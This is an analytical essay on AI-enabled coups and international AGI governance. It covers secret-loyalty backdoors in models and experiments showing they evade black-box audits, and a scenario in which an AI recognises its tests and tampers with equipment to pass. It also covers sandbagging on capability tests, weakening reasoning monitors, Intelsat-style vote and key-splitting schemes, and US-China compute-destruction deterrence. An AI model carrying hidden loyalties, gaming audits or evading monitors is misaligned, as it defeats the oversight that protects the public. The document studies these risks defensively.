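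Exclusive access to the AI could be enough for a coup even if no army or government department used it. One person would have superhuman help with political strategy, hacking and weapons design, while everyone else had older systems or none. Once AIs do the research, a lead of a few months might be decisive, because a single project could do more military research in that time than the rest of the world does in a decade. The others would get warning only if they knew what the AI could do, and its owner might hide this by telling it to perform badly on tests. A plotter would still need millions of voters to win elections with the AI's help, but could use it to run automated weapons factories with very few people who might report what they saw.

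The three reinforce one another. In the chief executive's story, private access to an unmonitored AI makes the secret loyalty possible. That loyalty then restores his private access after the committee officially removes it, because only he gets the AI's full and honest help.

### Defences, and what a determined member could do about them

Dictators' allies could threaten to rebel, and soldiers could refuse to fire. Forethought's proposed defences are meant to recreate those refusals in an automated system, starting with the AIs themselves. Forethought wants developers to train AIs to obey the law, refuse to help plant secret loyalties, and alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup.

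But much of the work of a coup is legal. Lobbying a senator is lawful, and so is looking for weaknesses in one's own computer network, though the knowledge could later help an attacker. An order to make the next AI loyal to the boss might also be legal, so the rules would have to forbid it separately. In a constitutional crisis, two branches of government could each claim to be acting legally. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that military AIs could stay out of such disputes and leave them to human soldiers, but that works only while there are enough human soldiers. People may also be unwilling to trust a robot to decide that its commander's order is illegal. On the *AI 2027* committee, a plotter would at least need every member's consent, including the intended victim's, to remove such a rule openly.

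Equal access to the AI would keep any one member from having much better help than the rest. Forethought proposes sharing strategic advice widely, giving hacking abilities first to the people who defend important systems, and having several government bodies oversee weapons research. It doesn't propose sharing everything, because wider access means more people who could misuse or leak a dangerous capability. And if the AI is secretly loyal to one member, it will help that member more even when all the members have equal access and ask the same questions.

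Audits are meant to catch that. Under Forethought's plan, independent auditors would examine the AI's internal workings, its training data, the code that produced it and that code's change history. Partners who distrusted one another could each send their own auditors. But every auditor with full access to the weights is another person who might copy them. One proposed consortium would divide the weights among the partners to try to limit that danger. The AI could also outwit its auditors. When the rival chief executives in the AI Futures Project's story have their own AIs inspect the leading one, it recognises the tests, tampers with the equipment and passes. The rivals remain suspicious, but the rest of the committee attributes their complaints to envy.

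A merger makes this problem worse. If there is only one advanced project, the only AI clever enough to carry out the audit may be the one under suspicion. Forethought therefore advises governments not to merge their AI projects unless they have to, though it grants that a merger could ease the race between companies and make the weights harder to steal. The committee in *AI 2027* was created by such a merger, which gave the rival companies' leaders seats on the committee but closed the laboratories that could have checked OpenBrain's work.

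Security inside the company could make a hidden loyalty harder to plant. The company could give different teams control of different stages of training, require several people to approve any change, and record a digital fingerprint of the finished weights so that anyone could later tell whether they had changed. These measures have to bind the chief executive as well as junior staff. They also slow people down, and because researchers retrain models constantly, the session that plants the loyalty may be hard to spot. The company in the chief executive's story never made security a priority because it feared losing time.

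A leader might remove these protections on the way to seizing power. Forethought accepts this but thinks the protections would still help. Changing some of them, such as the terms of a government contract, takes two parties. Many people who would seize power if they easily could might never work to create the opportunity. And before anyone knows who will be able to seize control, even powerful leaders have reason to want protection from the others. That last argument weakens once one partner can see that it is ahead, so partners would need to put the protections in place early. They could also build an AI to enforce their agreement, though they would still have to check whom it served.

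The AI Futures Project thinks a government that took the danger seriously could stop insiders from making AIs personally loyal to them, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing AIs from developing bad goals of their own. It recommends oversight that no employee can tamper with and a security system divided so that no one person or AI understands all of it.

### Whether auditors can find a hidden loyalty

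Researchers have begun to test this by deliberately planting loyalties in models. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained a small open AI model, in three sizes, to encourage harmful action when a user expressed extreme views that would help a particular politician, and to behave normally otherwise. The model showed this loyalty in about 70 per cent of the conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most one in 40 similar conversations without the trigger.

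The auditors could only converse with the models. They tried five ways of drawing out the secret, with 30 answers for each. They found nothing when they knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, or when they also knew which situations would trigger it. Once they knew the politician's name, the most successful method got a revealing answer 17 per cent of the time. Lamerton and Roger also trained a version on data in which only about 3 per cent of the examples carried the loyalty. None of its 150 answers revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew the name.

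These results are a little less discouraging for a committee, because its auditors would have a short list of suspects. They could try each of the twenty members' names thousands of times, so even a low success rate would produce some hits. But a plotter with a superintelligence could train it to withstand that kind of questioning, and the models in this experiment had little such training.

Auditors did better when they could examine more than their conversations with the model. In Lamerton and Roger's study, a second AI that read samples of the training data identified planted examples, but less precisely as the amount of harmless data grew. This helps only if the plotter has not hidden or replaced the records. Lamerton and Roger also describe an earlier experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025), in which one team trained models with hidden objectives and another tried to find them. Tools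 that examined the models' internal workings could recover the objectives, but direct questions never did under realistic conditions. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported in January 2026 that audits before release can catch an AI trained to sabotage the company overtly. An AI whose secret loyalty stays inactive until the plotter needs it should be much harder to catch.

Interpretability, the study of AIs' internal workings, is the most obvious hope for finding such a loyalty. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained on 3 December that Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to understand AI models completely and towards tools that can help with safety soon. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues,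 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical work.

Reading an AI's written reasoning, the simpler method that the *AI 2027* committee relied on at first, may be becoming less effective. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI has found one of its own new models harder to monitor than an earlier one. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade, and that the limits of many are poorly understood. A company can still choose to build an AI whose reasoning people can read. OpenBrain does this in the slowdown ending, but it has to accept a less capable system.

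Partners would also have to decide how much a clean audit should reassure them. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes the DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda, who is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate bad goals but thinks that "failure to do so tells us little." Suppose a committee member sees a 20 per cent chance that a colleague has planted a secret loyalty. A clean result from an audit that catches nine in ten such loyalties would cut that suspicion to about 2 per cent. If the audit catches only one in ten, the suspicion would still be about 18 per cent, and the member would have almost as much reason to strike first as before.

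False alarms could be just as dangerous. When Lamerton and Roger gave an automated auditor both the politician's name and the trigger, it drew loyal-looking behaviour from two of the three trained models in 40 per cent of its attempts and from the third in 50 per cent. But it also drew such behaviour from the smallest model in 70 per cent of attempts before any loyalty training. A committee that acted on a result like that could expel a member who had done nothing wrong.

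## Intelsat for AGI: voting shares, split model weights and deadlock

In 1964 a group of governments founded Intelsat to share a strategically important technology, under rules that gave one of them most of the votes. Intelsat owned and ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that it is a promising model for an international project to build AGI. William MacAskill, co-author of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, has since developed the idea into a detailed plan with vote shares, model weights that no country can unlock alone, and switches for shutting down data centres.

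### Why the United States shared its satellites

The United States could have built the network alone. It had launched its first communications satellite in 1958, 16 years before any European country did. But in April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first man in space, and President Kennedy wanted a victory in response. A shared network would also impress developing countries more than a purely American one. The likely alternative, a private system owned by the telephone company AT&T, would have served mainly rich countries.

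In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build a worldwide satellite network with other countries. European governments considered threatening to build a rival, realised that they lacked the technology, and negotiated together for the best terms they could get. The Americans insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia to counterbalance the Europeans.

Votes depended on how much each country expected to use the satellites. Under the 1964 treaty, which Britain published in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), the United States had 61 per cent, Britain 8.4, and France and Germany 6.1 each. Countries that joined later could hold no more than 17 per cent between them, and everyone else's share would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore never fall below 0.83 ×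 61 = 50.6 per cent. (Forethought gives the starting share as 60.1 per cent, which is probably a slip, because the United States could then have lost its majority.)

The Americans could carry ordinary decisions alone. On 14 kinds of important decision they needed another 12.5 points from the 39 that the other countries held, so the European countries, with 30.5, could block them by voting together. To break deadlocks, the treaty lowered the extra requirement to 8.5 points if the governing committee had not settled certain matters, including budgets, contracts and launches, within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5. On these matters, the Europeans could therefore delay an American plan for two months but could not stop it if those three countries supported it. In practice the committee made most of its decisions unanimously.

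### How the American share fell

To get these terms quickly, the United States promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later. Everyone expected the American technical lead to shrink, so the Europeans could accept a weak position at first and expect a stronger one later. The Americans mainly wanted to control the early choices, especially the type of satellite.

They kept the promise in the permanent treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), under which no member of the governing board could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. A substantive decision needed either two thirds of the votes, cast by at least four board members, or the support of all but three members, however few votes they had. The United States could no longer decide anything alone, and it needed at least three other members on its side to block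 a determined majority. COMSAT, which had managed the network from the beginning, handed over that job by 1979.

Intelsat later lost its near-monopoly to regional satellites, private companies and undersea cables. The United States began encouraging competitors in the 1980s. GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, reports that Intelsat's decision-makers had also come to see its intergovernmental procedures as too "cumbersome" for a fast-changing market. In July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites to a private company and gave its members shares in proportion to their investments, of which COMSAT received 21.8 per cent.

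The United States, the strongest partner in Intelsat, gave up its majority, and 28 years later the partners ended the arrangement by dividing the shares. This is encouraging, but the United States had little to gain from seizing the network. Its armed forces had their own satellites, and owning the civilian network outright would not have stopped other countries from launching competitors.

### A plan with nine founders

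MacAskill's plan, set out in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), has nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips but is not a founder, because MacAskill hopes leaving it out will make China more willing to join as an ordinary member.

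The United States would own 52 per cent of the project, and the other eight founders would own 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that don't train their own advanced AI, half divided equally and half by population. The project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote. Members would stop training their most advanced AIs outside the project. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence.

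A simple majority would settle ordinary matters. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the separate consent of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). These decisions include when to deploy the AI, whether to release its weights and what basic rules govern its behaviour. Those rules should, for example, prevent the AI from being loyal to one country or person, though a vote could not reveal a secret loyalty.

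At the start, the other countries could bargain by threatening to withhold chip-making machines from the United States, ban their citizens from working on American AI, or build a competing system. MacAskill thinks these threats would not have to be very believable, because the plan requires so little of the United States.

### Who can decide and who can block

The United States could pass any ordinary decision alone. The other members would together hold at most 48 per cent of the vote, so they could not pass anything without its support.

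For a major decision, the United States would need about 14.7 more percentage points, slightly more than Intelsat's original rule required. The other eight founders together hold 15, which brings the total to 67 per cent, just enough to pass. If almost any of the eight withheld its votes, the United States would need votes from other members.

This calculation assumes that every share carries a vote, but shares bought by companies would not. If companies bought all 23 per cent on sale, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5 per cent of the votes, and could reach two thirds by itself. The 10 per cent reserved for cooperating countries might not carry votes either, because the plan gives seats on the governing board only to countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment. In that case the United States would reach two thirds once companies had bought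 12 of the 23 percentage points on sale.

MacAskill does not specify how to count voteless shares, and the choice could determine whether the United States can decide alone. Suppose again that companies bought the whole 23 per cent, but that a major decision needed two thirds of all shares, with or without votes. The United States would then need 14.7 of the 25 percentage points that other countries held, which would make deadlock much more likely.

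If the shares were recalculated, the only remaining check on the United States would be the founders' separate consent, which any four founders could withhold to block a major decision. But the draft treaty at the end of the plan omits this requirement, perhaps by oversight, and requires only two thirds of the votes for a major decision. Because amending the treaty is a major decision, a United States with 67.5 per cent of the votes could lawfully remove every other protection in the draft.

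Restoring the founders' consent would solve that problem, but enforcing the agreement is also a major decision, so the United States could still veto any penalty against itself. Its partners would need a way to resist without winning a vote.

### Splitting the key to the weights

The plan would therefore encrypt the weights, if technically feasible, so that nobody could read them unless six founders agreed. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, another version of the plan, suggests doing this with a method from cryptography. Simply cutting the encrypted file into nine parts wouldn't work, because any founder could ruin the whole file by destroying its part.

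Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to divide a secret among any number of people so that a chosen number of them can recover it and any smaller group learns nothing. Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Draw a straight line that starts at a height of 7 and rises by a random amount, say 3, with each step. After one, two and three steps its heights are 10, 13 and 16, and each person receives one of these numbers. The people with 10 and 16 can see that the line rises by 6 in two steps, so they can trace it back to 7. Someone who has only the 10 could draw a line through it from any starting height. (Real systems use only the remainders after dividing by a large prime number, so that one piece doesn't even make some secrets likelier than others.)

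For nine founders, the line becomes a curve that takes six points to pin down:

*q*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

Here *s* is the secret and the other five coefficients are random. The first founder receives *q*(1), the second *q*(2), and so on. Six founders together have six equations for six unknowns and can work out *s*, but with only five equations every possible value of *s* still fits what the founders know. The secret would probably be the short key that unlocks the weights, and each founder could store a complete encrypted copy of the weights.

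A thief would have to steal six pieces. The founders could regularly replace all the pieces without changing the secret, and old pieces would not work with new ones. If accidents destroyed three pieces, the remaining six would still open the file, but four founders could make it permanently inaccessible by destroying theirs.

The Five Eyes countries have five pieces, one short of the number needed to unlock the weights. The four chip-supplying countries have just enough to keep the weights locked if they all refuse.

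The United States might object for a different reason. Six of the other eight founders could unlock the weights without it, even though it can veto any vote. Shamir noted that some people can receive more pieces of the key than others, which would solve this. If the United States had four pieces, the other founders had one each, and unlocking took nine, the United States would have to agree to any unlocking and would still need five partners. But it could then also keep the weights locked on its own.

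### A copy that is already running

Encryption protects weights in storage, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the AI. Shamir's example was a machine that signs a company's cheques. Three executives insert their cards, and the machine rebuilds the signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The method works because the executives trust the machine and the job is short. A superintelligence might run for months, and half of the project's computers would be in the United States. Once six founders had agreed to start it there, the American government might copy the decrypted weights or keep the AI running after its partners withdrew their consent.

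The weights would also be exposed during training, because the company that builds the AI has to work with them before anyone can encrypt the finished version. Each new model creates the problem again. MacAskill's examples of possible contractors, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are all American or American-owned, so the American government would have considerable power over any of them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a report by the research organisation RAND which found that, without a government's help, it may be impossible to stop well-resourced states from stealing weights. The American government would be best placed to provide that help, but it would also be the partner most able to take the weights.

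Splitting the key could still discourage a seizure. Suppose the United States took over the computers on its own territory. If each founder held one piece of the key, six of the other eight could unlock their stored copy and run it on the half of the project's compute outside the United States. The United States would then face a rival system with roughly equal compute instead of having sole control. Giving it a veto over the key would remove this protection.

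### Kill switches

MacAskill wants every data centre to have a kill switch that the leaders of all nine founding countries can access. He mainly worries that the United States might take full control of the data centres once it has AGI.

It isn't clear whether one leader could use the switch alone. If so, each founder could threaten to shut the AI down whenever it disliked a decision, which would give it a veto over the whole project. Hackers or accidents could also trigger the switch. If each of the nine countries had a 2 per cent chance per year of triggering it by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken shutdown would be about 17 per cent a year.

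Requiring several countries to act together would make mistakes much rarer. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) mentions a similar device that could disable AI hardware remotely once enough parties had signed an instruction. Four would be a natural threshold, because four founders can already keep the weights locked. But a seizure might take minutes, and in that time four governments would have to notice it, agree on what was happening and act.

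The United States could also disable the switches on its own soil. If a switch works by receiving a signal to stop, soldiers can defeat it by cutting a cable. Chips that needed regular permission to keep running would be harder to defeat, since cutting the cable would stop them. But the engineers who maintain those chips would still be working in buildings that the American government could occupy.

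MacAskill accepts that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for" the switches. He mentions a milder version in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and may destroy only its own. No founder could then hold the entire project hostage, but the threat would be weaker. If ownership of the chips followed ownership of the project, the eight smaller founders could together destroy just 15 per cent of them. (The scenario *AI 2040* builds a whole consortium on threats to destroy compute.)

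Bostrom prefers a model that avoids much of this machinery. Investors around the world would own shares in one or more AGI companies, and established property law would protect those shares. If the United States broke its word, foreign governments could seize data centres on their own territory as a last resort. This model would be simpler to set up, but it would rely even more heavily on the American government to respect limits on its own power.

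### How safety from seizure can produce deadlock

Each extra founder whose consent the project requires makes a seizure harder and a deadlock more likely. Suppose each founder refuses a reasonable request to unlock the weights one time in five, and a founder plotting to unlock them for itself has a one in five chance of obtaining each of the other eight pieces, by persuasion or theft. If these chances are independent, the results are as follows.

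| Founders needed to unlock | Founders who can block | Chance that a reasonable request fails | Chance that a plotter gets enough pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2% | 6% |
| 6 | 4 | 9% | 1% |
| 7 | 3 | 26% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 2 | 56% | Less than 0.01% |
| 9 | 1 | 87% | Less than 0.001% |

With these numbers, six looks like a sensible compromise. Moving from six to seven would reduce an already small danger but almost triple the rate of failed requests. But real founders would not act independently. The Five Eyes countries might well hand over their pieces together, and a dispute about chip exports could lead the other four to refuse together. Both risks at a threshold of six would then be higher than the table's figures.

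Deadlock can also make a seizure more attractive. Suppose the shared project is worth 52 to the United States if it works and nothing if it deadlocks, while seizing the AI already running in American data centres is worth 40. If the rule requires six founders, the project works 91 per cent of the time and is worth about 48, so the United States has reason to keep to the agreement. If it requires seven, the project is worth only about 38, less than a seizure. The stricter rule protects the stored weights but gives the United States a reason to seize the running AI instead. A real deadlock would rarely destroy all of the project's value, so this example exaggerates the effect, but a partner who can't get a decision will still compare waiting with acting alone.

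The harm from a deadlock depends on the default, which is what happens when no proposal gets enough votes. Here, a new model stays locked. That is good if the main danger is using it too soon, but bad if a country outside the project is catching up or the members urgently need the model to defend themselves against a cyberattack. In those cases, the founders who lose least from delay can demand concessions from the rest.

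An AI already in use raises the opposite problem. If it keeps running by default, the United States can ignore a deadlock, since it controls the ordinary decisions and hosts half of the computers. Its partners would be safer if permission to run the AI expired every month unless six founders renewed it. But any four founders could then threaten each month to stop the AI. As hospitals, power grids and armies came to depend on it, a shutdown would also harm the countries that ordered it, and the United States might stop believing that they would carry out the threat.

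Intelsat's 60-day rule suggests a compromise in which the number of founders needed would fall if a dispute went on too long. This works less well for a split key. A drop from six founders to five would let the Five Eyes countries unlock the weights without anyone else, so they could just wait out the 60 days. The key's threshold also wouldn't fall automatically. Someone would have to hand out a second set of pieces that any five founders could combine, and the holders might combine them before the 60 days were up.

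The most important default is what happens to the treaty itself if members cannot agree on its replacement. Like Intelsat's first agreement, MacAskill's would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements by 2045 or within five years of the development of AGI, whichever came first. The draft has no rule for missing that deadline. Intelsat's first agreement stayed in force until its members replaced it. They had hoped to do so by January 1970 but took until February 1973, and the United States kept its majority for those three extra years.

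Under a similar default, the United States would keep winning ordinary votes during the years when the project was most likely to build a superintelligence. Its partners could also be in a weaker position than Intelsat's European members, who expected to gain strength before the second negotiation. The partners in an AGI project would get much of their strength from the chip supply, and Forethought acknowledges that the United States could stop depending on them once it owned enough chips. A promise to share more power later would then come due when the partners were least able to enforce it, which is Powell's commitment problem again.

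### The case for giving partners only a few decisions

MacAskill gives the United States so much control because he thinks it would reject anything less. The central idea, explained in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is that most of the benefits of an international project come from letting other countries influence a few decisions. The United States would run the project day to day, so the partners would have fewer occasions to obstruct one another.

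He thinks most of the gains come from two features. The project should be the only one building AGI, at least for a while, so it can slow down when the work becomes dangerous. It should also make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. He expects coalitions of democracies to resist tyranny better than a single democracy. Neither feature requires Canada or Japan to vote on budgets and staffing.

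Intelsat's history supports part of this argument. A small group reached agreement in two years because the deal gave the Americans most of what they wanted and put off the rest. Intelsat later complained of slow decisions, which is a reason not to give every member a say in everything. But Intelsat faced commercial competition when it made those complaints, and an AGI project with a monopoly would have less need to decide quickly.

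The argument's weakness is that a partner who runs the system from day to day can gain power through ordinary decisions. A simple majority might decide who guards the data centres, which engineers have access and which security systems to buy. The project might also use a new AI for its own research long before any deployment that requires a major vote. Adding security staff, access to the weights and internal use of the AI to the list of major decisions would help, but any four founders could then block those decisions too.

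MacAskill calls the project tentatively desirable and says that many of its details are surely wrong. He has grown more hesitant about it since he wrote the plan. He now thinks it more likely that AIs' improvements to their own software will produce only a fairly modest acceleration, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve the problem of giving AIs the right goals.

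## AI 2040: a US-China consortium held together by the threat to destroy compute

MacAskill's plan gives the partners of the United States kill switches, but half of the data centres would be on American soil, where the army could protect them. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Larsen, Kokotajlo and four colleagues released in July 2026, would put the data centres out of the army's reach. Under Plan A, the course it recommends, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds its own in Canada. The chips in these data centres stop working unless the rival government keeps sending a coded permission. Either government could destroy most of the other's compute, but it would have to expect to lose its own in return. The scenario calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It is related to a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang,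 in which states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance.

In the scenario, the two governments make their deal in 2029. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how they would check on each other. They would let the few factories that make AI chips supply only licensed customers, trace existing chips through sales records, and move those chips into data centres that the other side can inspect. The scenario's team expects this to account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

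From about 2030, the partners hold back improvements in AI software while compute keeps growing. Companies may still study new methods but must publish them, and a consortium of governments decides which are too dangerous to use. Research data centres publish what they are doing, while customers' conversations stay private. In the mid-2030s the partners pause at AIs about as capable as the best human experts and use them to work out how to make a superintelligence safe. They build it in 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that it would arrive in 2030 without the deal.

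The United States and China share control over the development of AI, not over a single system. Dozens of companies run their own AIs, and each government regulates its own companies. A partner that wanted sole power would start an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve AI, and try to reach superintelligence before anyone could stop it. Other countries would have little say, and Astral Codex Ten describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

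The plan ends in 2040 partly because its designers don't expect the deal to last. Alexander cites two earlier agreements that failed: New START, the American-Russian nuclear arms treaty, which broke down over Ukraine in 2023, and the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years. A government could also use the missing 1.5 per cent of chips to build a superintelligence in secret, although the team calculates this would take more than a decade.

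### How a pause could make a breakdown worse

Tom Davidson thinks the deal could make its own failure much more dangerous. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he compares the deal to halting a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. The wood stands mostly for compute, which grows about 100-fold by 2033 and about 10,000-fold in total by 2040.

The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold rise in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By 2033, compute has risen tenfold twice, so an explosion would run 25 times faster than in 2030. By 2040, it has risen tenfold four times, so an explosion would run about 600 times faster than in 2030. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

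These results depend heavily on the fivefold estimate. If each tenfold rise only doubled the speed, the year would shrink to three months in 2033 and about three weeks in 2040. Nobody has observed a full intelligence explosion, and a rule that holds for the first tenfold rise may fail by the fourth, when something other than chips could limit the speed. But even three weeks would give governments very little time to agree on what to do.

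Unused software methods also accumulate, because companies publish the ones that the consortium bans. A government that broke the deal could apply all of them at once. More companies and countries would also have enough compute to start an intelligence explosion. Anyone who suspected that another party was about to start one would be tempted to go first, which is Powell's first-strike problem, and the reward for going first would grow each year the deal lasted.

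Whether the deal is worth this danger depends on the risk without it. Suppose the deal has a 70 per cent chance of lasting until 2040, with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe if it lasts and an 80 per cent risk if it breaks down. The overall risk is then 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 80 = 31 per cent, so the deal makes sense to anyone who expects a higher risk without one, as Kokotajlo does. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview from late July 2026, he said that people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the race continues. He put the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 per cent.

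The team has also run about 100 role-playing exercises. Around ten began with the United States and China already interested in something like Plan A, and those went much better on average. But roughly two failed in a way that resembles Davidson's warning. The governments limited the compute used for AI development but didn't open their research to each other, and they made little progress on safety. A new administration then lifted the limits and raced to superintelligence, and the AIs took over. In another game, the AIs were safe, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. Ten games are too few to establish how often such a deal would fail, but the game that ended in dictatorship illustrates how two partners could keep their bargain with each other at everyone else's expense.

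### Catching a breach and stopping it

The threat to destroy compute is useful only if the other side notices a breach before the intelligence explosion is over. Kokotajlo relies on open research to make breaches visible in time. An inspector who visits once a month gives a company a month to cheat, and might mistake dangerous work for harmless safety research. If companies publish their logs online as they work, rival companies and governments can read them too, and they have good reason to complain about a breach.

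Davidson doubts that such monitoring would be reliable against a government determined to cheat, especially one with millions of expert-level AIs looking for flaws in the equipment. He suggests training AIs everywhere to refuse to look for such flaws, though engineers need to find the same flaws to strengthen the equipment. If detection took three days, a fifth of a two-week explosion in 2033 would already be over, and by his figures an explosion in 2040 would be finished. Stopping an explosion halfway might not help much, because the cheating government could keep copying its new weights and methods to a safe place and then rebuild with a head start.

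Withholding a permission code kills nobody, but a government might secretly have disabled the mechanism in its own chips. Foreign sites guard against this because troops sent there would be harder to fool. Kokotajlo expects that if troops approached, the staff would wreck the chips rather than hand them over, which would also put the compute out of use. He prefers Mongolia to northern Virginia because Chinese missiles landing near Washington could easily start a world war. But an American government planning a breach could fly soldiers into Mongolia to hold its data centres there for the few days it needed. Davidson would therefore ban American forces from Mongolia and the surrounding area, and apply the same rule to other countries.

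Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than as countries with their own interests. Kokotajlo replies that if Canada refuses, some other country will agree. A host could ask for money, a share of the data centres and access to their logs, and it would also gain physical power over the chips. These benefits may well attract hosts, but they also bring more governments into the negotiations. A host could threaten to damage the chips or refuse to let troops cross its border. Kokotajlo thinks that negotiations over who may destroy what could plausibly wreck the deal.

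### China's choice after an American breach

Suppose the monitoring works, and China learns within an hour that the United States has started an intelligence explosion. China can either destroy the American data centres, after which the United States will destroy China's, or leave them alone and race. Davidson considers this the weakest point in the plan, because he thinks China might well choose to race.

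Destroying compute would cause certain and immediate damage. The destruction would also have to extend beyond the data centres, because a country that kept its chip factories and robots could soon replace them. Plan A therefore confines factories and robots to special zones within the rival's reach, so carrying out the threat in full would destroy most of the physical economy on both sides. Davidson points out that Nvidia alone has successfully lobbied the American government against export controls on its chips. The pressure against destroying most of the economy would be far greater.

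Carrying out the threat would not help China win the race either. In the scenario, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20 per cent. Each country also keeps some chips in storage, beyond the other's reach, and these are split as compute was before the deal, with 80 per cent held by the United States and 8 per cent by China. Destroying the rest would cut China's compute from more than half of the American total to a tenth.

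Nuclear deterrence doesn't have this problem, because the victim of a nuclear attack has already suffered terrible damage and has much less to lose by hitting back. After a breach of Plan A, China's economy would still be intact until China punished the breach, so fear of retaliation would discourage China from acting and protect the country that cheated.

A rough calculation shows how likely disaster must seem to China before it should carry out the threat. Suppose everything China has at stake is worth 100, and it would lose 40 of that by carrying out the threat. Suppose also that the United States would still have a one in four chance of winning later with the work it has saved, which would leave China with nothing. Carrying out the threat is then worth 0.75 × 60 = 45. If China does nothing, it keeps the full 100 unless the American intelligence explosion leads to disaster, so it should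 act only if it thinks the chance of disaster is above 55 per cent. Once AI has become so important that China would lose 70, the threshold rises to about 78 per cent, so the threat becomes less believable during the same years that an explosion becomes faster.

Kokotajlo agrees that destroying compute would be hugely expensive, and wants it to be, so that nobody does it over a tariff. He expects governments to threaten it only to prevent something they fear even more, and to use ordinary diplomacy for everything else. He accepts that the threat could fail. A new president might favour AI at a time when safety research had made real progress, and American companies might announce that they could now build superintelligence safely. Other governments would have doubts but would not want to wreck their economies over something that would probably turn out fine, so the United States would go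 ahead. He thinks this would still be better than the present course, because the world would have had several more years to prepare and the other governments would hold back only if they thought the danger was fairly low.

That last reason is doubtful. In the example above, a 50 per cent chance of disaster isn't enough to make China act. It holds back because destroying the compute would have such serious downsides and might not work, so its restraint is weak evidence of how safe it thinks the explosion is.

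Leaders might also disagree about whether there was anything to punish. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique of the plan, points out that radar stations give a clear sign of a nuclear launch, whereas the warning of a dangerous intelligence explosion might come from a panel of experts known for disagreeing with one another. A government that spent several days listening to them could act too late.

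### Adding a third power

Plan A is meant to let other countries catch up with the leaders, which makes the deterrent harder to arrange. Suppose Europe catches up and builds some of its data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States could then destroy only some of Europe's compute by itself and would have to trust China to destroy the rest. Davidson warns that China and Europe could instead start an intelligence explosion together.

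In the coalition model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the weaker of two plotters should expect to be the next victim, which gives it a reason not to join the plot. This is some reassurance, but the weaker party would have to realise that it was weaker, which is difficult when capabilities change within days.

The partners could instead let each major power destroy all the compute in the world. No pair could then shelter its own data centres, but a single reckless leader could wreck everyone's economy. *Is it Actually a Deal?* raises this concern even with two powers, since an unstable American president could set off the destruction for reasons unrelated to AI. China might also destroy the compute deliberately if it depended less on chips than the United States did. If the two economies started at the same size, and the destruction cost the United States half of its economy and China a quarter,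 China's would end up 50% larger than America's.

### Letting AI systems carry out the threat

Davidson suggests that as the compute builds up, the partners could have highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detected a breach. China's hesitation would no longer matter, so the United States would have little reason to hope it could cheat and escape punishment.

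This would make the threat more believable, but it would also make mistakes much worse. If each side's system had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten years would be about 18 per cent, and each could destroy most of the world's industry. The designers would also have to define a breach precisely enough for a machine to act on it, although experts might not agree on what one looks like. If they defined it narrowly, a government could cheat just outside the definition.

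The system would bind a government only if its leaders could not switch it off in a crisis. Both sides would then have to be sure that it had no secret loyalty, since whichever side it served could destroy the other's economy and spare its own. They would need this assurance years before they expect to know how to make a superintelligence safe. A more limited system, which stopped sending permission codes and left any bombing to people, would be easier to reverse. But it would not threaten a government that had already disabled the code requirement in its own chips.

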